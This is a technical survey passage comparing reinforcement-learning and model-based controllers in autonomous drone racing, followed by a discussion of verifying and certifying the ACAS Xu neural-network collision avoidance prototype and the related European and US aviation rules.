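The time-optimal trajectory fails because it uses all the available thrust, leaving none for corrections. Suppose the reference accelerates at 40 m/s² and the real drone manages only 36. The drone is half a metre behind after half a second and two metres after one second, and no controller can close the gap. If the reference has already turned a corner by then, the drone cuts the corner to follow it. With the same thrust shortfall, a policy rewarded for progress only reaches the gate a little later.

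To separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the objective, Song and colleagues first used both MPC and reinforcement learning to optimise the tracking objective. MPC tracked better in both simulators. They then used the same learning algorithm to train one policy on tracking and another on gate progress, without domain randomisation. With realistic aerodynamics, the gate-progress policy passed every gate, while the tracking policy failed. They concluded that reinforcement learning performs better because it "optimizes a better objective", not because it is a better optimiser.

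The second experiment is convincing because it changes only the objective, but it doesn't show that the better objective requires reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues write that classic optimal control methods can't optimise gate progress, because most of their solvers need smooth objectives. In *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, Zhao, Guan and Li (2025) avoid this problem with a model-based controller that needs no derivatives. Like MPC, it replans at every step. It adds random changes to its previous plan, simulates the resulting flights and averages the plans, giving exponentially more weight to those that score better on the objective. When much of a planned flight lies beyond the current gate, the reward for approaching the next gate can dominate and make the drone miss the current one. The controller therefore also penalises planned positions near the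 current gate according to their distance from it. Zhao and colleagues report near time-optimal flight in simulation and on a real drone, with performance that matches or exceeds that of methods that follow a reference trajectory. So optimal control can also gain at least part of the advantage of the better objective.

### Objections from the control side

The failure rates in the table are for controllers set up for maximum speed. In earlier work, researchers limited the thrust the trajectory could use, and the tracking controller succeeded in every real flight, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. A contouring controller that an expert had tuned at the track averaged 5.8 seconds. For a race, a controller that laps in 5.35 seconds with 85% success may be the best choice, but an operator inspecting a bridge would probably prefer the slower one that succeeded in every flight.

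Kunapuli and colleagues argue that many comparisons have favoured learning in three ways. The learned policy trains on the objective that researchers measure, on the task they test, and often with information about the upcoming trajectory, while a person tunes the conventional controller by hand, often in hovering flight. Kunapuli and colleagues removed these differences by having a computer tune a *geometric controller*, a fixed formula with eight adjustable gains, on the same reward and trajectories as the learned policy. After this tuning, the learned policy's average position error in simulation was 11.9 centimetres and the geometric controller's was 15.8. For a quadrotor with an arm, the errors were 11.8 and 13.6.

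The learned policy recovers faster from a large initial deviation but keeps a small constant offset, while the geometric controller's error goes to zero. When the quadrotor with the arm had to catch a ball within 0.79 seconds, learned policies succeeded in 65% to 72% of attempts and the geometric controller in 30%. With two seconds available, every controller succeeded at least 94% of the time. On the reward itself, the geometric controller led by 13.8 to 13.6 out of a possible 15 with the arm, but the learned policy led by 14.2 to 13.4 without it. The figures therefore support Kunapuli and colleagues' conclusion that geometric control beats reinforcement learning on reward only for the quadrotor with an arm.

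Their most worrying result for learning was how much the policy's performance depended on an accurate simulator. A policy trained without motor lag and thrust limits scored 2.9 out of 15 when tested with them, compared with 13.1 for a policy trained with them. The geometric controller scored about 12.7 either way.

Tuning can change how controllers rank even when none of them is learned. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller*, compared four conventional controllers in simulation. When each got the same number of trial settings, one moved from last place to first, although its lead partly depended on a wider search range for one gain. They also replayed computing delays measured on real processors. Delays from a desktop computer ended the flights of three of four MPC versions, and delays from a small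 onboard computer ended the flights of all four. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations removed the missed deadlines, which shows that an MPC can lose a comparison because of its software settings.

These objections weaken the claim that MPC had reached its limit in Song and colleagues' races. They don't affect the experiment with one learning algorithm and two objectives, which didn't use MPC.

### Races and comparisons since Swift

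A race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 had stricter conditions. Every autonomous drone had to fly with a single camera and without motion capture at any stage. MonoRace, built at Delft University of Technology, won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy with three layers of 64 units that sends commands directly to the motors 500 times per second. The drone reached 28 metres per second, about 100 km/h, and beat three human champions in successive knockout rounds.

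MonoRace's official winning times in the first two rounds were 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the pilot it later met in the final won the same rounds in 23.06 and 20.74 seconds. The organisers' results list no finishing times for its human opponents in any of its three races, and none for MonoRace in the final, so the final is weak evidence about speed. A rival team with separate planning and control modules reached 43.2 km/h in the autonomous time trial, according to *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025). The two teams' vision systems differed as well as their controllers, so comparing their results doesn't test reinforcement learning against planning.

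Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies with different rewards and different amounts of randomisation. The most reliable policy completed 38 of 43 flights but took about 23 seconds, while the one that won the autonomous time trial completed five of seven flights in about 17 seconds. In simulation, with every parameter varied by up to 30%, each policy succeeded about 90% of the time. The simulator predicted real lap times well but crash rates less well, because it left out errors in the vision system.

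The time-trial winner crashed twice, both times when accelerations exceeded the range of its sensor. The team then replaced the saturated readings with predictions from a physical model of the drone, and the next three flights succeeded. Loose camera cables caused other crashes. Randomising the drone's dynamics had not prepared the policies for either fault.

Some recent comparisons add disturbances. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) tested MPC and a learned policy on a simulated shape-changing quadrotor, pushing it from different directions as it descended. The learned policy recovered fully from pushes far stronger than those in its training. *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control* (2026) is fairer than most comparisons because some of its learned and MPC baselines use the same method to estimate the disturbance.

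*Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on safety systems for cars, calls reinforcement learning the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of handling, ahead of expert humans and MPC. The evidence supports that ranking for lap times on a track known in advance, but not for slower tasks or new tracks. Zhao and colleagues point out that racing policies are trained for one track and generalise poorly, whereas a model-based controller can plan for a new one.

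### Conditions outside the flight record

A successful flight also doesn't show how close the loop was to instability. Doyle's fragile LQG loop, for example, would pass every test in which the actuator matched its model. Song and colleagues accidentally tested a weaker actuator when an old battery lost much of its voltage, and their policy still finished its laps. That policy completed all 15 laps on their fastest drone, but in only five flights, so the failure rate could still be as high as 45% per flight at 95% confidence.

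The tests did not cover some other changes. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting differs from its training data, and unlike human pilots, it never learned to continue after a crash. MonoRace could not detect other aircraft. This caused no harm in its races against humans, but in a race between four autonomous drones it caught up with a slower one and flew into it.

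## Certifying a neural network for aircraft collision avoidance

A drone that shares the sky with airliners can endanger their passengers, so an aviation authority has to approve its collision avoidance system before it enters service. ACAS Xu is one such system for unmanned aircraft. An early prototype that used neural networks never became a certified product, but it is now one of the most popular test cases for neural-network verification.

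### From a table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu tracks a nearby aircraft, the *intruder*, and gives its own aircraft one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, or a left or right turn that is either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second). Its designers scored every advisory in every state in advance using *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from possible outcomes. A state consists of the distance to the intruder, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The resulting table holds 600 million numbers, five scores for each of 120 million states.

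*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB even after the designers reduced it by a factor of 180, while existing avionics hardware could handle about 120 MB. Julian and his colleagues trained a network with about 600,000 parameters to reproduce the scores, reducing storage to 2.4 MB. Small errors in the scores can change which advisory scores best, so they penalised the network more for underestimating the best advisory's score or overestimating the others. The network still disagreed with the table in 2.02% of the states, about 2.4 million.

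It was also 50 times slower than the table. Julian and colleagues therefore replaced it with 45 small networks, only one of which runs at a time. There is one for each combination of the nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and the five previous advisories.

In 10 million simulated encounters, the first set of small networks had 25% more near-collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty in the table that made the scores jump sharply between neighbouring states, which a continuous network fits badly. The researchers left this penalty out of the training data and added it back to the network's output. The other cause was that training had widened the gaps between scores so much that the adjustments engineers make to the scores before use changed the networks' advisories too little. After the researchers retrained the networks on the adjusted advisories, the rate was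 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.472 for the table. If all encounters count equally, that is a difference of about 21 near-collisions in 10 million encounters, which is too small to show that the networks are safer.

### Why software certification doesn't fit

In conventional certification, engineers break the system's requirements down until each one corresponds to a piece of code. They then test every requirement and check whether the tests run all the code. Any code the tests don't run suggests a missing requirement or an unintended function.

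Both steps lose their value for a neural network. The program only multiplies, adds and replaces negative numbers with zero, so a handful of test inputs can run every line. The behaviour depends on the parameters, and no single parameter implements a requirement. When Julian and colleagues removed the smallest weights from their large network, the advisories changed at points scattered over the whole range of encounters.

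In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe the general problem, which is that functions are inferred from data instead of coded from requirements. ACAS Xu is an unusually easy case, because the table specifies the right advisory at 120 million grid points. A network that recognises runways in camera images has no such table. But even for ACAS Xu, the specification covers only the grid points, and the aircraft will almost always be between them.

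### Proving properties of the networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked the prototype's networks for all inputs in a region, including those between the grid points. Like the verifiers described earlier, it searches for a violation of each property and divides the problem into cases according to which ReLU units are active. Each network has 300 such units, so in the worst case there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the program could rule out most of them early.

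| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Held for 41, ran out of time on 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Held for all | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
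| Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right turn | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Ran out of time | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Failed | 11 hours |
| Three other checks for consistent advisories | 1 each | Held for all | 5.5, 28 and 50 hours |

Altogether, 130 of the 171 checks succeeded, 36 found a violation and 5 ran out of time. The times leave out the unfinished checks.

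The 35 failures of the second property were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, so after a turn they may give "clear of conflict" the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The engineers had to use their judgement to decide that the property was wrong. The failure after a weak left turn was a real discrepancy with the table. Simulations had also revealed it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

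Katz and colleagues also tested how far the inputs could change without changing the advisory, but at only five test points on one network. At two of the points, a change of 0.05 could alter the advisory, while at the other three no change of up to 0.1 did. If the inputs are scaled to a range of 1, as in Julian and colleagues' training, 0.05 corresponds to about 3,000 feet of distance. Katz and colleagues' program uses rounded arithmetic, and they acknowledge that its safeguards against rounding errors don't amount to a full guarantee.

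### Open loop and closed loop

All these properties are *open-loop*, meaning that each concerns the network's output for one input. Whether two aircraft collide depends on a long sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft respond.

The scalar plant x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + u(t) shows the difference. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy always pushes towards the target, so that u is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. Both u = −0.1·x and u = −3·x have this property. But the first policy multiplies the state by 1.1 at each step and the second multiplies it by −1.8, so both closed loops are unstable.

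Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop. They assumed exact sensors, aircraft that follow advisories immediately and perfectly, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line, all of which favour the system. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, just beyond the system's range. The encounter is unsafe if they come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation.

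Their method works backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small cells, 1,267,200 of them in the first attempt.
2. For each cell and advisory, calculate all the states one second earlier that would have led there.
3. Run the networks on these earlier states, rounded to a grid, and keep only those where they would really have given that advisory.
4. Repeat until no states are left, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are out of range, which gives an unsafe encounter.

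Rounding the inputs makes the number of network runs finite, but the method then proves safety only for a system that rounds its inputs. When the method finds an unsafe encounter, the researchers replay it on the original networks. If the encounter is harmless there, they refine the grid and search again.

The search found an unsafe encounter within a minute, and the original networks also failed in that encounter. In one case, a slow drone was told to turn as soon as a fast intruder came into range, which satisfies a rule such as "never give clear of conflict when an intruder is directly ahead", but the aircraft still came too close. Speed alone doesn't make such encounters hopeless. A drone flying straight towards the intruder at 100 feet per second, the lowest speed allowed, can get 500 feet off the intruder's line with about 14 seconds of strong turning, and the intruder needs about 46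 seconds to arrive even at top speed.

Bak and Tran found another encounter particularly worrying. The intruder was catching up from behind, but the drone was already moving away from its path. The advisories turned the drone back into that path and caused a near-collision. In a third encounter, the network's advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision, when the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. The two values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

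The method also proved safety, but only for a narrower range of conditions. The rounded system had no unsafe encounters when the drone flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. But 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 km/h, much faster than most drones fly, and the original networks failed at 964 feet per second. The rounded system was also safe when the speeds were fixed at 200 feet per second for the drone and 185 for the intruder.

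Even these proofs check the separation between aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,000 feet per second each close by 2,000 feet in that time, so they could in principle cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

Bak and Tran's results don't show that the compression caused the failures, because they analysed only the networks, and the original table might fail in the same encounters. Their networks also had 50 units per layer, compared with 45 in Julian and colleagues' version, so the final networks may behave differently. But Katz and colleagues checked networks of the same size and design as Bak and Tran's, from the same early prototype, so a closed-loop system can be unsafe even when many properties of its networks have been proven.

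### How much testing would be enough

Without a proof for all conditions, an engineer has to rely partly on tests. Suppose each trial fails independently with probability p. Then n trials in a row succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np) for small p. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The X-15's adaptive autopilot had flown 64 times before its fatal flight. By this rule, that record showed only that fewer than about 5% of flights would be fatal.

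The same calculation works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. For large passenger aircraft, the usual limit for a failure that would destroy the aircraft is one per 10⁹ flight hours. Showing this by testing would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying continuously would need 34 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the required time rises to 4.7 × 10⁹ hours.

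Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center made this argument in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered ways around it, such as running several independently written programs together. Suppose two programs each fail with probability 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which takes only about 100,000 hours of testing per program to show. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour with a probability of about 10⁻⁹. But if only 1% of one program's failures coincide with failures of the other, the probability that both fail is 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 300 times the limit. Showing that coincidences are rare enough would again take billions of hours. Two networks trained on the same table would be especially likely to share mistakes.

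### Simulation, rare events and prior evidence

Simulated flight is much cheaper than real flight, and engineers can skip the hours in which nothing happens. Suppose a drone meets another aircraft on a dangerous course once in 1,000 hours. A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour then allows one failure in a million encounters, and 3 million simulated encounters without a failure are enough. Julian and colleagues ran 10 million. Their networks would have failed such a test quickly, with near-collisions in about 1.5 of every 10,000 encounters. Some of these may have been unavoidable, though, and a near-collision usually isn't a collision.

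The bound holds only for encounters like those in the simulator. If a sensor fault that the simulator omits occurs once in 10⁸ hours and always causes a collision, the real failure rate is at least ten times the limit, no matter how many simulations succeed.

Simulations can also miss failures that the simulator is able to reproduce. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters in which the aircraft started with some vertical separation and then lost it. The batches averaged 0.07 unsafe encounters each, so about 93% of such batches would contain none. A tester who ran one of these could correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁶, but not that the system is free of failures.

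*Importance sampling* makes failures more frequent in the test and corrects for this afterwards. If p(x) is the probability of encounter x in operation and q(x) is its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures instead of one. For aircraft at the same altitude, unsafe encounters occurred in the 150 million random simulations only when the intruder flew faster than 900 feet per second and the drone flew slower than 500. These speeds made up 9% of the sampled encounters. If an engineer draws half of the test encounters from this group and the other half from the full range, these failures appear six times as often, and each counts as one sixth of a failure.

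The second half of the sample is necessary because Bak and Tran also found an unsafe encounter at the same altitude with the drone flying at 882 feet per second. None of 150 million simulations produced such a case, so these cases add at most about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter to the average failure rate. That figure assumes that all speeds are equally likely. An operator whose drones always fly at 880 feet per second may have a much higher failure rate.

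*Splitting* divides a rare failure into several more common steps. If one in 1,000 encounters brings the aircraft within some distance, one in 1,000 of those brings them closer still, and one in 1,000 of those ends in a failure, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹. Estimating each step to within about 10% takes around 100,000 simulations, or 300,000 in total, whereas direct simulation would take 10¹¹ to observe 100 failures. Splitting works well when near misses lead gradually to failures, but it may work badly when a tiny change in an angle reverses the advisory, as in the encounter described above.

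*Prior evidence*, such as a proof or experience with similar systems, can also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose engineers are confident with probability c that the system never fails, and otherwise know nothing about its failure rate. After t hours without a failure, the worst case is a failure rate of about 1/t, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up already and a much lower one would do less harm. The probability of a failure in the next hour is then at most about

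(1 − c)/(e·t), with e ≈ 2.72

for c close to 1. For c = 0.9, a more exact calculation shows that reaching 10⁻⁹ takes about 39 million hours. For c = 0.9999 it takes 37,000 hours, which a fleet could manage. Almost all the assurance then comes from c, so the engineers must justify a 99.99% confidence that the system has no faults. The open-loop proofs for ACAS Xu wouldn't justify it. Every retraining also produces a new network, to which the hours flown by the old one no longer directly apply.

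### From generalisation bounds to European rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with learning theory. Its 2020 study with the Swiss company Daedalean, on design assurance for neural networks, discussed generalisation bounds as a form of evidence. Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that the study also defined a framework called *learning assurance*, which would require applicants to justify their data and training process. In guidance quoted by Aviation Today (2021), EASA describes the main challenge as guaranteeing that training on sampled data leads to adequate performance on "unseen operational data".

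A calculation for ACAS Xu shows how difficult this is with the simplest bound. One of the small networks has about 11,000 parameters, which allow 2 to the power 352,000 different networks when stored as 32-bit numbers. Each network learns from about 2.7 million states. If these were independent samples, the bound for many candidate rules from the first section would limit the gap between training and operational error to 21 percentage points, about ten times the large network's total disagreement with the table. But the states come from a regular grid, so the bound doesn't strictly apply.

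Testing the finished network on new data gives a much better bound, because the network doesn't depend on the test sample. With a million independent encounters, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.14 percentage points, and if there are no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶ on the failure rate per encounter. More refined bounds can improve on the 21 points, but none can do much better than a large independent test. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineer has to rely on other parts of the aircraft, such as the run-time monitors described earlier.

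EASA has since funded a research project called MLEAP on these questions. EASA (2023) told stakeholders that the project's aims included "quantifiable guarantees" of generalisation and empirical, statistical and formal methods for checking robustness. The project also covered *stability*, meaning that a model doesn't change much when its data change. This is closer to algorithmic stability than to closed-loop stability.

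None of this work had led to binding rules for machine learning on aircraft by September 2026. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) lists its main documents. It published a roadmap in May 2023 and, in March 2024, the second issue of a *concept paper* with guidance for systems that assist or cooperate with people. On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026) doesn't mention that proposal among the recent publications.

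The third issue of the concept paper is still a proposal. EASA (2026) announced it in June and invited comments until 12 August 2026. This issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all.

### The American roadmap and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024, and there appears to be no later version. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA’s initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*, the FAA acknowledged that the industry lacked a method for assuring the safety of AI. The roadmap sets no dates for adopting AI, whereas the European one expects fully autonomous airliners around 2050 (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*).

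Bezzecchi and colleagues contrast EASA, which develops general standards first, with the FAA, which starts from particular applications. The FAA's approach has an advantage for ACAS Xu, because the table and the small number of inputs allow evidence that no general standard could demand. But a method that depends on a table is little help in certifying a later applicant's camera system.

Industry committees write many of the technical standards that both authorities accept. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on machine learning in 2019. The committee published a statement of concerns about the existing standards in 2021. Its main project is a standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025, and that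 month SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target publication date. It is unclear whether the committee met that date.

The Air Current reports that the first version will cover only models trained by supervised learning and then frozen. The ACAS Xu networks fit this description, since they were trained to reproduce a table and don't change in operation. The drone racing policies don't fit because they come from reinforcement learning, and an adaptive controller like the X-15's doesn't because it isn't frozen. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of June 2027.

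### Where the requirements come from

The themes and questions in EASA's September 2026 paper draw on several fields. Applied to the ACAS Xu prototype, the main ones look like this:

| Requirement | Origin | What it could mean for ACAS Xu |
|---|---|---|
| Representative data | Learning theory | Test encounters distributed like real ones |
| Adequate performance on new data | Learning theory | A bound on the near-collision rate from fresh encounters |
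| A declared operational domain | Both fields, in different forms | Limits on speed, distance and the intruder's manoeuvres |
| Robustness of the model | Mostly software verification | No change of advisory after a small change in the inputs |
| A link to the aircraft's safety assessment | Safety engineering, with control theory where feedback matters | An analysis of the closed loop |
| Control of software versions, cybersecurity | Neither | A record of every retraining, protection of data and networks |
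| Explanations, human oversight, ethics | Neither | A remote pilot who understands an advisory and can override it |

In learning theory, the operational domain describes the distribution from which the data should come, and rare encounters have little weight. Control theory treats the domain as an uncertainty set, so a single unsafe encounter inside it refutes the guarantee. Julian and colleagues simulated a distribution of encounters, while Bak and Tran searched the set for any unsafe one, so the same prototype could look about as safe as the table in the simulations and unsafe in the search.

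Control theory is the least visible part of the list. EASA's paper addresses how the evidence for a model connects to the safety assessment, but it doesn't call for a stability margin, a region of attraction or a proof about the closed loop. This makes sense for software that recognises objects or sorts maintenance records, because its output doesn't directly steer the aircraft. For a collision avoidance system, it leaves the most important evidence to the safety assessment. Without an analysis of the closed loop, an applicant could meet the requirements for data, generalisation and robustness with networks like those that turned a drone back into an intruder's path.

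*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report released in the United States in June 2026, evaluates verification methods for flight control and collision avoidance. Its abstract still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.
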